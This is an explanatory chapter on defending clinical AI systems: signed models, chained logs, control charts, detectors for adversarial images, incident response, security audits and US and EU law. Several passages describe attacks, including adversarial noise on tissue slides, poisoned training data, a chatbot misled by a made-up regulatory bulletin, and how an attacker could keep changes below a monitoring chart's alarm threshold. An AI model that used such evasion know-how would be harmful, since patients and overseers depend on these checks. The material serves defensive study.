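Suppose a hospital stores a scan's hash when the scan arrives and recalculates the hash a month later. If the hashes match, the scan is, for all practical purposes, unchanged. If they differ, the file has changed, though perhaps only because a program compressed it to save space. The comparison doesn't protect against an intruder who can edit both the scan and the stored hash.

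A *digital signature* solves that problem with a pair of keys. The scanner creates the signature by calculating the scan's hash and combining it with a private key that never leaves the machine. Creating a valid signature requires the private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature therefore proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this content.

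A valid digital signature on a scan doesn't prove that the scan is new or belongs to the right patient. An intruder could resend last year's healthy scan with its genuine signature. To prevent this, the scanner has to sign the patient's identity, the date and an examination number along with the image, and the archive has to reject any examination number it has already received. Clerks also need to correct misspelled names, which would invalidate a signature over the whole file, so it makes sense to sign the image and the labels separately. The DICOM standard for medical images has allowed digital signatures for more than twenty years, but few hospitals use them.

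Neither tool helps when the data are false before anyone signs them. If a glucose sensor reports 250 when the true value is 110, a signature guarantees that the pump receives 250. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their work on tissue slides, suggests that a supplier could etch a noise pattern too fine to see into the glass slides or cover slips. The scanner would then photograph the pattern along with the tissue and sign an image that was already corrupt.

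### Signed models, attested hardware and chained logs

A model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that lists each file with its hash. The developer signs this manifest, so one check covers every listed file. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, publishes a tool that does this for models of any format or size. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

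Google (2025) recommends checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, builds it into a product, or uses it to train another model. The guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the computers that trained the model. A model trained on poisoned data still gets a valid signature, as would Practice Fusion's corrupted alert. Hospitals should also check that the manifest covers the decision threshold and the list of rules. Changing "flag above 50%" to "flag above 60%" can do as much damage as changing the model, and the threshold may be stored in a separate settings file.

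The hospital should repeat the check while the system runs, because encryption protects a model during the download but not afterwards. Sharif makes this point in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Sharif also proposes that the system sign each output together with the version of the model that produced it, and states that no system in production does this yet.

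*Remote attestation* extends the check to the computer itself. As Amanna and Shinde explain, some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't read. In outline, the processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip, and the hospital compares that hash with the expected one before it sends any patient data. This is useful when the algorithm runs on someone else's servers. Attestation proves which program started, but that program may still be easy to fool. A language model that follows a false note in a patient's record would pass, since nobody has altered the software.

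Logs need protection too, because an intruder who changes a decision will want to change the record of it. In a chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Each log entry's hash is computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so editing entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. An intruder who controls the log's computer could recalculate the whole chain, so the system should send the latest hash to a separate organization every few minutes. If it does so every ten minutes, the intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries unnoticed.

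Chaining log entries doesn't reveal an entry that a compromised program never wrote. For a prescription renewal service, comparing the number of approvals in the log with the number of orders pharmacies received would reveal missing entries. Each entry should hold the input's hash, the versions of the model and settings, the output and any human override. The original inputs should be kept elsewhere. The log matters more in hospitals than in most places because break-glass access relies on a later audit, which can't be trusted if someone can rewrite the log.

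### Signs that something is wrong

When an attack changes no signed file, a defender has to look for indirect evidence. The simplest is an unusual input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FDA researchers, tested ways to catch CT images taken in the wrong orientation. A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the software flagged any list more than three standard deviations from normal. The best version caught 98% of the wrongly oriented images but also flagged about 15% of the correctly oriented ones. An attacker's image would usually be much harder to catch, because it would have the correct orientation and show the correct body part.

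Tampering is easier to detect in a machine's behavior than in images. Zorz describes medical devices as odd but predictable. If a scanner has exchanged data with the same three computers for six years and suddenly contacts a fourth, a phone call is warranted to find out why.

Disagreement between two models, or between two sources of data, may also be a sign of tampering. Abtahi and colleagues propose running the current version of a model alongside its last two versions and having radiologists review cases where they differ, especially if those cases come from one patient group. This unvalidated check could show that a recent retraining introduced an error, but it would miss an error that all three versions share. For language models, comparing two sources of data is probably more useful than comparing two models. The false diagnoses that got through Kearns's redesign came in reports that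 looked like any other, so their form would not trigger an alarm, but comparing them with the laboratory's own result might.

An easy and underrated check is to run the same test cases through the system every morning. Many image classifiers and risk scores are deterministic, so an unchanged case should get exactly the same score each day, and any difference is close to proof that someone has changed the software. A few of the cases should score near the decision threshold so that they reveal small changes to it. If someone moves the threshold from 50% to 52%, the result changes for a test patient at 51% but not for those at 5% or 95%. The cases have to follow the same path as real ones, with a block after the algorithm so that they never produce a real order. Their names and arrival times should vary, or altered software could recognize them and return the expected scores. Even then, the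 check will miss a backdoor if none of the cases contain its trigger.

### A control chart for approval rates

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a machine slips out of adjustment. The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from normal until they amount to something. To detect a rise, it uses this formula:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

Here xᵢ is today's measurement, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a week of low measurements doesn't hide a later rise. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the signs of xᵢ and μ reversed, detects a fall. Zamzmi and colleagues report that k is commonly set to half a standard deviation and h to four.

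Suppose an insurer's algorithm handles 500 requests a day and normally approves 70% of them, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from day to day. Then k is 1 and h is 8. On day 4, someone secretly loosens one of the approval rules.

| Day | Approved | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0 + 71 − 70 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 68% | 0 + 68 − 70 − 1 = −3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 72% | 0 + 72 − 70 − 1 | 1 |
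| 4 | 73% | 1 + 73 − 70 − 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 74% | 3 + 74 − 70 − 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 72% | 6 + 72 − 70 − 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 74% | 7 + 74 − 70 − 1 | 10, alarm |

No single day looks alarming. A rule that flagged only days more than three standard deviations from normal would have required a rate above 76%.

The FDA-led team found a similar difference in a simulation with 100 CT images a day. After a month, the share of wrongly oriented images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. The three-standard-deviation rule raised one on day 37 and no more after that, so a busy engineer might have dismissed it as a fluke. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) also reports few false alarms and short delays when CUSUM was used to track a model's performance. These changes were simulated, and nobody was trying to keep them under the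 alarm threshold.

An attacker who tries to evade the chart can do so fairly well. In the insurer's case, an attacker might cause only two or three wrongful approvals a day, which raises the approval rate by half a percentage point. By the standard tables for these settings, the chart would take about 74 days on average to raise an alarm. It also raises a false alarm about every 168 days, so an alarm after 74 days would be weak evidence of tampering. An attacker who wants to change only ten decisions a year will never show up on the chart.

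Raising h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) tried thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations on clinical risk models and recommends none of them. It advises fixing an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance and setting the threshold with data from the hospital's own patients. It also warns that the average delay makes a high threshold look better than it is, because the average excludes changes that the chart never catches. False alarms also increase with the number of charts. An insurer that keeps one chart for each of 50 clinics, with the settings above, should expect a false alarm every three or four days.

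The choice of what to chart may matter more than the threshold. Some developers use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes charting how often clinicians disagree with the judge when they audit random cases. In its example, software that writes up visits starts leaving out follow-up instructions, but the judge's scores stay the same, so a chart of those scores would not reveal the problem.

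### Ten altered decisions among 100,000

A detector that examines each decision has a different problem. Suppose attackers have altered 10 of 100,000 decisions. The detector flags 95% of altered decisions (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, rates that would look excellent in a paper.

Suppose 10 of 100,000 decisions have been altered, and a detector flags 95% of altered decisions and 1% of unaltered ones. On average, it will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which only 9 or 10, just under 1%, are real. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person more than four weeks of full-time work, and long before finishing, that person would have learned that alarms are nearly always false.

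A second check on the flagged cases can greatly change these figures if its errors are independent of the first detector's. The table assumes that the second check has the same sensitivity and false positive rate as the first.

| | Altered decisions flagged | Genuine decisions flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Plus an independent second check | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
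| Plus a second check that repeats half the first one's false alarms | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |

The independent check leaves 19 cases to review, which takes about three hours. But an average of one of the ten altered decisions in each batch now goes undetected, up from one in every two batches.

The last row shows what may happen if a hospital buys two detectors that both examine the image. A patient with a metal implant or unusual anatomy could set off both. Errors in a check of the file's signature, or in a comparison with last year's scan, are more likely to have unrelated causes.

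Checking which clinics the alarms come from takes almost no extra work. If 200 clinics each sent 500 of the decisions, a typical clinic would have five false alarms. If all ten altered decisions came from one clinic, it would have about 14 alarms, two-thirds of them real. Chance alone would produce a count that high at some clinic in roughly one batch in seven. This check helps detect fraud, where one submitter repeats a trick, but not an attack on a single patient.

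### Detectors tested on medical images

Adversarial noise tends to be fragile, and *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that exploits this. The detector adds a little random noise to an image and runs the classifier again. A genuine image's score hardly changes, but an altered image's score usually swings back toward the correct diagnosis. Across chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three networks and four kinds of attack, the method caught 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms in the example above.

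The test counted only successful attacks on images the classifier had originally got right. The paper cites "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" but doesn't test one, so this claim goes further than its evidence. An attacker might well defeat the defense by averaging over many noisy copies of an image, which is the usual way around random defenses.

Earlier medical detectors performed poorly once attackers tried to make altered images look normal. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) tested six of them on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. It measured the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 50% is guessing. Most scores were close to 100% against ordinary attacks, but most fell below 80% against attacks built to resemble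 normal images. Many fell below 50%, meaning those detectors tended to rate the altered images as less suspicious than the genuine ones. With the threshold set to reject 10% of genuine retinal photographs, five of the detectors caught at least 98% of one standard attack but between 0% and 36% of the disguised version. The attackers knew the classifier but not which detector was in use, so hiding the detector's design would not have helped.

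*Medical Aegis* (2021) reports that its detector achieved an AUC above 90% for most attacks, even when the attacker knew everything about it. That is a good result, though developers are rarely the best people to find weaknesses in their own defenses. *GraphRectify* (2026) still describes detectors as often easy to bypass with attacks designed around them, and it tests its own detector against such attacks.

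Wang and colleagues trained a detector to recognize the noise their own attack adds to tissue images. The larger of two versions caught 99.78% of attacked images and passed 99.52% of clean ones, which means about 480 false alarms per 100,000 clean images. The result applies to only one family of noise patterns. In the same paper, a blurring filter largely restored the models' accuracy under the original attack, but accuracy fell sharply again in all seven models when the researchers redesigned the attack to account for the filter.

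Fake or removed tumors require a different detector, one that looks for traces left by the software that altered the scan. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector on CT scans altered by a single image generator and tested it on scans altered by others, since a hospital can't know which generator an attacker will use. Its AUC averaged 92.0%, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method, and ranged from 84% to 99% depending on the pair of generators. The detector also maps how suspicious each part of a scan looks, and the map's peak fell inside the altered region about 71% of the time. This gives a radiologist somewhere to look, which radiologists in the CT-GAN study lacked when a nodule had been removed. All the scans came from one public collection of chest images, so a hospital would need to test the detector on its own scanners first.

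### Telling an attack from drift

*Drift* is a non-malicious change over time in patients, equipment or practice that alters a model's inputs or accuracy. A new scanner, a flu season or a revised guideline can shift the same monitoring charts as an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of internet-connected devices rather than hospitals, found no clear overlap between drift alarms and the training examples whose labels the researchers had flipped, and warns against treating such an alarm as proof of poisoning. Steady charts are also weak evidence that a system is working properly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on fraud detection, points out that fraudsters who imitate honest customers leave the inputs looking normal while the decisions get worse.

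The quickest way to narrow down the cause is to run the stored inputs from before and after the change through a copy of the software whose signature is known to be good. If this copy gives different answers from the live system, the live software or its settings have changed. If it gives the same answers, the change is in the inputs, and the next step is to check whether they match what the scanner, laboratory or pharmacy originally sent.

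For tissue slides, Wang and colleagues set out a sequence that also covers false data at the source:

- Scan the patient's slide again. If the new image is clean, somebody probably altered the old one in storage or on the network.
- If the new image also sets off the detector, scan a reference slide known to be clean.
- If the reference slide sets it off too, suspect the scanner. If not, suspect the patient's slide.

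A similar test works in imaging, where a technician can scan a dummy with a known "nodule", and in laboratories, which can run a blood sample with a known potassium level.

The pattern of affected cases also helps distinguish drift from an attack. Drift from a new scanner should begin on the day it was installed and affect everyone scanned on it. A change that favors one clinic's claims, or begins minutes after an unusual login, looks more like an attack. These signs aren't conclusive, since an attacker might well choose the week of a software upgrade. The first steps of the response are the same either way, because a model that misses cancers is equally unsafe whether the cause is a new scanner or sabotage.

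### Stopping the system, and what a false stop costs

The response to an alarm is, in order, to stop automatic action, switch to a safe fallback, preserve the evidence, work out how long the problem lasted, find the affected patients, restore a verified version and notify everyone who needs to know. At all hours, someone on duty must have the authority to take the first two steps without consulting others.

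Shutting down a system in response to an alarm also does harm. In June 2024, criminals encrypted the systems of Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for King's College Hospital, Guy's and St Thomas', and other services in London. The hospitals stayed open but lost quick access to most blood results. They postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. Because they couldn't match blood types at the usual speed, they used so much O-negative blood, which is safe for nearly everyone, that the health service appealed for donors. King's later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was a contributing factor. A hospital that disconnected its laboratory feed because of a false alarm would cause some of the same harm.

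A rough rule is to stop when

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the attack is real, B is the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and C is the harm that stopping does. If a day of undetected attack would do 20 times as much harm as a day's stop, stopping is worthwhile once p exceeds 5%. A single alarm from the detector in the example, at just under 1%, doesn't justify it. An alarm that an independent check has confirmed, at 47%, clearly does.

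Smaller steps are justified much earlier. Holding one flagged decision for a clinician delays it by a few minutes. Returning one clinic's requests to review before action delays them by a few hours, while the rest of the service continues. An insulin pump should switch to manual mode on fairly weak evidence, because a false reading could kill the patient overnight, while manual mode causes only some inconvenience and less steady glucose.

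The fallback has to be safer than the system it replaces. For the pump, that means fingerstick tests and a preset background rate of insulin, not a complete stop. If there are enough radiologists, they can read the urgent scans first. A physician can review each renewal request, and many US states let pharmacists supply a few days' tablets in the meantime. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that switching off software that blocks unsafe outputs or moves urgent cases to the front of the line may remove a safeguard, so someone should verify the fallback before the system goes live.

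A fallback does not help if it uses the same corrupted data. Reverting to last year's model, for example, does not fix a compromised archive. Attackers may also learn what triggers a stop and cause one deliberately, which is another reason to prefer responses that affect only the suspicious cases.

### Evidence, recall and repair

After a stop, it is usually better to disconnect the affected computer from the network but leave it running, because some traces of an intruder exist only in memory and are lost when the power goes off. Staff should then copy the memory, model, settings, logs and stored inputs, and hash each copy at once so that they can later show that nobody changed it. They should do this before reinstalling anything, because reinstalling destroys the evidence. A device keeping a patient alive is an exception, because the patient's safety comes first.

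The period of compromise starts when the system was last provably sound, not at the first alarm. If the morning test cases passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday, the software probably changed in those 24 hours. A CUSUM chart gives a rougher estimate by placing the start of the change just after the sum was last zero. In the insurer's example, this estimate is day 3, one day before the real change. For poisoned training data, the period may go back to the model's release, many months earlier.

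If the software was at fault and the hospital kept the original inputs, it can easily find the affected patients by running every input from the period through a verified version and listing the decisions that differ. If the insurer's loosened rule had been in force for 30 days, the insurer would rerun 15,000 requests and might find about 450 wrongful approvals. Clinicians could start with the riskiest procedures that haven't happened yet.

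If the inputs were false, rerunning the algorithm on them repeats the error. The patients need a new scan, blood test or conversation, and the hospital may have to recall everyone whose data passed through the compromised machine. People who received a false "all clear" should come first, because they have no reason to come back on their own and their disease may be progressing. False positives are more likely to be caught, since most lead to further tests, but a patient may already have had an unnecessary biopsy or be taking an unnecessary drug.

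The hospital should close the attacker's way in before reinstalling the software, or the same person may be back within a day. It should also replace passwords and any signing keys the intruder could have copied, since a stolen key produces valid signatures. The version it restores should date from before the compromise, because a recent backup may contain the alteration. The restored system then has to pass the daily test cases, and until the charts look normal, clinicians should approve its decisions before they take effect.

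Notification comes last in the list, but some of it has to happen earlier. Clinicians who are acting on the system's output need to know as soon as it stops. The vendor also needs to know early, because the same attack may be working at every other hospital that uses the product. The law sets deadlines for reporting some incidents to regulators. Patients need a message that says which decision may have been wrong, what to do about their medicine or appointment today, and whom to call. Telling someone to stop taking a heart drug could be dangerous, so a clinician should write the instructions for each drug or condition.

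## Auditing security before release and afterwards

In a security audit, people who didn't build the software attack it under agreed rules, and the vendor repairs what they find. The first audit ideally happens before release, because monitoring begins only when patients already depend on the system. Further audits are needed afterwards because the software, its data and the amount of human review all change.

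### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to release a prescription renewal service like Utah's. The auditor and the company first agree on the scope of the audit, which lists the exact version, everything around the model, and the attackers in the threat model. If the scope covers only the chatbot, nobody will test how the service handles a doctored label.

The auditor then needs at least a working copy of the whole service, with the live settings and invented patient records. An auditor who also has the source code and the model's parameters can calculate attacks instead of searching for them, and will find more in the same time. A vendor that doesn't want to hand these over can let the auditor work on the vendor's computers.

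The tests and pass marks should be in writing before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a vendor that finds 6% of attacks succeed could then set the limit at 10%. Each attack needs its own limit, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The limits should also be stricter where the harm would be greater. For example, the company might allow no wrongful renewals of a blood thinner in 300 attempts, but a few of an allergy tablet.

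The auditor's report should describe each failure in enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it. After the vendor repairs the algorithm, the auditor should retest it with cases the vendor has not seen. For example, an auditor who has written 200 misleading notes might show the vendor 100 and keep the other 100 for the retest. If the notes the vendor saw now mislead the algorithm 1% of the time, but the others still mislead it 30% of the time, the vendor has blocked particular notes without fixing the weakness.

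Something similar allegedly happened with US medical record software. In 2017 the records company eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle Justice Department claims. One allegation was that the company had prepared for a certification test by typing the test's 16 drug codes into its software, instead of giving the software access to the complete list.

### When to audit again

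| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or settings | Every attack, on the final adapted model |
| New data source | Who can write to it, and whether false data or inserted text gets through |
| Wider permissions | The worst action that a manipulated model could now take |
| Less human review | Every attack, with pass marks that assume the new level of review |
| A newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the system |

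A reduction in human review is a reason for a new audit, but it is easy to overlook because the software has not changed. Suppose attackers get a wrongful approval in 4% of attempts, and a physician who reviews every case before a decision is issued catches half of these. Then 2% of attempts succeed. If the service later cuts review to 5% of cases, and physicians still catch half of the wrongful approvals they see, 3.9% succeed. If the audit's limit is 3%, the service would pass with full review and fail with reduced review.

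A vendor that updates its software every two weeks can't have a full audit each time, but it can run an automated set of attacks on each update and save full audits for larger changes.

### AI agents as auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who could carry out these tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Michael Eniolade, University of the Cumberlands, July 2026) examined whether AI agents could. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and a written audit specification. It had at most 40 commands to write its own code for four tests, combine the results into a "Security Posture Score" and file a report.

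The tests are:

- Small-perturbation robustness (35% of the score). A one-step attack shifts every input slightly, and the test measures how much worse the model becomes at ranking sick patients above healthy ones.
- Membership inference (25%). This attack tries to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. If a developer trained a model only on patients of an HIV clinic, the answer would reveal a diagnosis. The attacker trains similar models, learns how their outputs differ between patients they have and haven't seen, and looks for the same difference in the target.
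- Calibration (20%). Among patients to whom a model gives a 70% risk, about 70% should turn out to have the condition. The test sorts predictions into ten bands and averages the gap between predicted and actual rates. An average gap of 8.3 percentage points or more scores zero.
- Boundary attack (20%). Starting from 50 patients whom the model classifies correctly, the test moves each one's data step by step toward a similar patient in the other category. It counts the steps until the decision changes, up to 100.

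The task had six versions, one for each combination of two datasets and three kinds of model. One dataset has 569 breast biopsies and the other has about 70,000 intensive-care records. Three AI models attempted each version three times, for 54 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while GPT-4o completed 11 of its 18 (61%).

Five of GPT-4o's seven failures ended without a report, and one produced an empty file. In the seventh, the four component scores were right but the total was 34.84 instead of 56.84, so anyone who uses an agent this way should have ordinary code recalculate the total. The 54 runs cost about $47 in all. Newer models will probably do at least as well.

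### What a single score hides

The formula is:

score = 100 × (0.35 × perturbation + 0.25 × membership + 0.20 × calibration + 0.20 × boundary)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. A total of 80 or more earns the verdict "production", 65 to 80 is "conditional", and anything lower is "not recommended". These are the reference results that Eniolade used to mark the agents' work:

| Data and model | Perturbation | Membership | Calibration | Boundary | Total |
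|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies, logistic regression | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 56.8 |
| Biopsies, random forest | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 71.2 |
| Biopsies, hardened trees | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 90.4 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 55.6 |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 59.6 |
| Intensive care, hardened trees | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 77.7 |

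The two logistic regressions have nearly the same total score but need different repairs. A small change to the inputs makes the biopsy model rank patients almost exactly backward. The intensive-care model resists that attack fairly well, but its predicted risks are so far off that it scores zero for calibration.

A model can also get a high total score despite doing very badly on one test. The perturbation score is 1 minus the fall in the AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. If the attack reduces a perfect model to guessing, the AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the perturbation score is 0.5. (According to the paper's text, such a model scores near 0, but the paper's formula gives 0.5.) With full marks on the other three tests, the model's total is 82.5, so it is rated "production" even though a slight change reduces it to guessing.

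Nearly half of the score has little to do with manipulated decisions. Membership inference is a privacy test, and all six models passed it easily, each earning at least 24 points. Calibration involves no attacker, though it matters if the software uses predicted risk to decide which cases to escalate.

Eniolade set the weights in a companion paper, drawing on the views of specialists in clinical informatics, compliance and machine-learning security. Nobody else has validated them, and changing them can change a verdict. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the perturbation test to the boundary attack would raise the biopsy logistic regression's score from 56.8 to 66.5 and its verdict from "not recommended" to "conditional", even though its ranking would still collapse under the attack.

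Even the perfect scores are doubtful. The hardened models consist of decision trees, which have no gradient for an attack to use, so the test used an attack calculated on a simpler substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the hardening may have worked, or that the attack may have been ineffective because it was based on the substitute. If the hardened biopsy model were no more robust than the random forest, its total score would fall from 90.4 to 73.6, below the threshold for "production".

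The size of the attack is also odd, because every input in the biopsy data could change by 0.15 in its original units. The average area of a cell nucleus in that dataset is about 650 and the average smoothness is about 0.1, so a change of 0.15 barely affects the area but can more than double the smoothness.

The agents also had a much easier job than a human auditor. They were given the attacks, the formulas and the report format, and they succeeded by matching known answers. Claude's totals didn't vary between runs partly because it chose the same starting number for its random choices as the reference solution. To find an unknown flaw, an auditor has to notice something nobody wrote down, such as that a clinic can resubmit a refused request until it passes. None of the four tests checks for poisoned data, inserted text or a stolen password, and all six models are much simpler than the networks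 that read scans.

The study shows that agents can cheaply repeat a well-specified test. They could therefore run the automated checks after each update, leaving experts more time to look for new attacks.

### What evidence to ask for

A hospital considering a system, or a regulator judging it, usually sees only what the vendor chooses to show. Checklists don't help much. For example, *Article 15*, a guide to the EU rules from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A vendor could truthfully answer yes even if the reports showed that its system had failed.

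| Ask for | How an unsafe system could pass without it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the version tested and the version in use | The auditor tested an older or better-protected copy |
| The threat model, including the attackers it leaves out | Nobody considered the vendor's own staff |
| Attempts and successes for each attack | An average hid one terrible result |
| Proof that each attack works on an undefended model | The attack was broken, so it never succeeded |
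| Unrepaired flaws, with dates for repair | The vendor promised repairs and didn't make them |
| Who chose and paid the auditor | The auditor wanted the vendor's next contract |

Vendors may reasonably refuse to publish working attacks. They can still release the counts, the exclusions and the auditor's signed conclusions.

### What US law requires

The main US security law for medical devices is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in December 2022. It applies to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. To get one authorized, the maker must give the FDA a plan for handling flaws found after sale, including a process for outsiders to report them. The maker must also release patches, list the device's software components, and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity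 Premarket Submission Deficiencies* (2026) notes that failure to comply is a prohibited act. Devices already authorized when the law took effect in March 2023 are exempt until a change requires a new FDA review.

The current advice on how to comply is in the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3. It replaced a June 2025 version, and DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revisions as minor changes and technical clarifications. The guidance covers threat modeling and security testing, and it applies even to devices that never connect to a network. But it isn't binding, and its use of "should" means only that something is recommended. Section 524B sets no maximum attack success rate. The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices is more specific about attacks on models and lists data poisoning among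 the threats.

Some decision-support software is exempt from device rules under a law from 2016. To qualify, it must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must advise a health professional who can independently check the reasons for its recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The exemption assumes a human reviewer, so software that acts alone or advises patients directly shouldn't qualify. In principle, then, removing the clinician should bring more software under FDA review. In practice, several systems with little human review are outside it:

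| System | FDA device review | Who else can demand security |
|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore and the MiniMed 780G pump | Yes | Hospitals and other buyers |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Hospitals adopted it without FDA authorization | Hospitals |
| Utah's renewal service | None so far | The state, through its contract |
| Cigna's PxDx and the WISeR software | No, because they judge payment | Insurance regulators for Cigna, CMS for WISeR |

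The opinion piece *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that Utah has no authority to decide whether the renewal service is a medical device, and that the state's agreement doesn't require the FDA to be satisfied before the service expands.

The HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic patient records at hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it applies to many systems that the FDA does not review. These organizations must protect the integrity of records as well as their confidentiality, but the rule does not specifically require them to test for attacks on models. In January 2025 the US health department, HHS, proposed a much stricter version that would require encryption, a second proof of identity at login and yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

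That proposal is not law, and the existing rule applies until HHS finishes the rulemaking, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has reclassified the proposal as a long-term action and moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, calls such dates "typically aspirational".

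### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring adversarial tests. *Article 15* requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It requires an "appropriate" level of security but sets no pass mark. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, including by understanding their limits, being aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping them. It doesn't require a clinician to approve each decision, so a system under sampled review could comply.

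As of December 2026, neither article applies to medical systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed both. They will now apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in medical devices that need outside certification, and from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. These uses include emergency triage and public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for health care, so the Act regulates some coverage algorithms that US device law leaves out.

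If a maker sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption avoids disrupting hospitals, but it gives makers a reason to delay redesigns that would improve security. In the meantime, existing EU device law requires protection against unauthorized access.

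The 2028 date may not be final. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules to make them the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release of September 30, the German association of TÜV testing companies warned that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members may gain from certification work, but the warning shows that the question was still open this autumn.

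### Outside testers and unanswered reports

Some testers find flaws without a contract. In *coordinated disclosure*, a tester reports a flaw privately, gives the vendor time to repair it, and then publishes it. Software vendors commonly get ninety days.

Mindgard's dispute with Doctronic shows how security auditing after release can fail. Doctronic twice closed Mindgard's report of an attack on the public chatbot. The attack required only a made-up regulatory bulletin, according to The Next Web. Mindgard couldn't safely test whether it also worked on the live prescription pilot, because that would have meant trying to get a real prescription by deception, which is a crime.

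Security reports can go unanswered for ordinary reasons. A small company may send them to customer support, where an automated system closes them. Staff who receive many worthless reports may overlook a good one. Many reward programs exclude tricks that make a chatbot say something it shouldn't, because these tricks don't crash software or leak data. An engineer may also not know what to do with a report about a manipulated language model, because there is no simple patch.

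For a clinical decision algorithm, a vendor's disclosure policy should promise:

- a reply from a person within a few working days, and a first judgment of the danger within two weeks
- a scope that includes manipulated decisions as well as leaks
- a test copy that matches the live system and contains only invented patients
- no legal action against testers who act in good faith and avoid real patients
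- a deadline for repair, and a much shorter one for temporary protection if patients are at risk
- an explanation before the company closes a report, with a chance for the tester to dispute it
- notice to every customer, and permission to publish afterward.

The promise about legal action matters because a company can still sue good-faith security researchers, even though the US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not charging them under the main computer-crime law.

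Temporary protection can be quick to put in place while a proper repair is still being developed. A prescription renewal service can take a drug off its list in minutes, or send every request for it to a physician. A flawed insulin pump is harder to deal with because patients can't go without it, so the tester and the maker may agree to withhold technical details until replacements arrive.

Outside testers can't replace an independent evaluation. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* noted in March that Utah had planned no independent evaluation after the launch, and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The volunteer clinicians now reviewing the pilot's results are judging whether renewals were medically sound, not whether the service is secure against attack.

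### Whether the law should require adversarial tests

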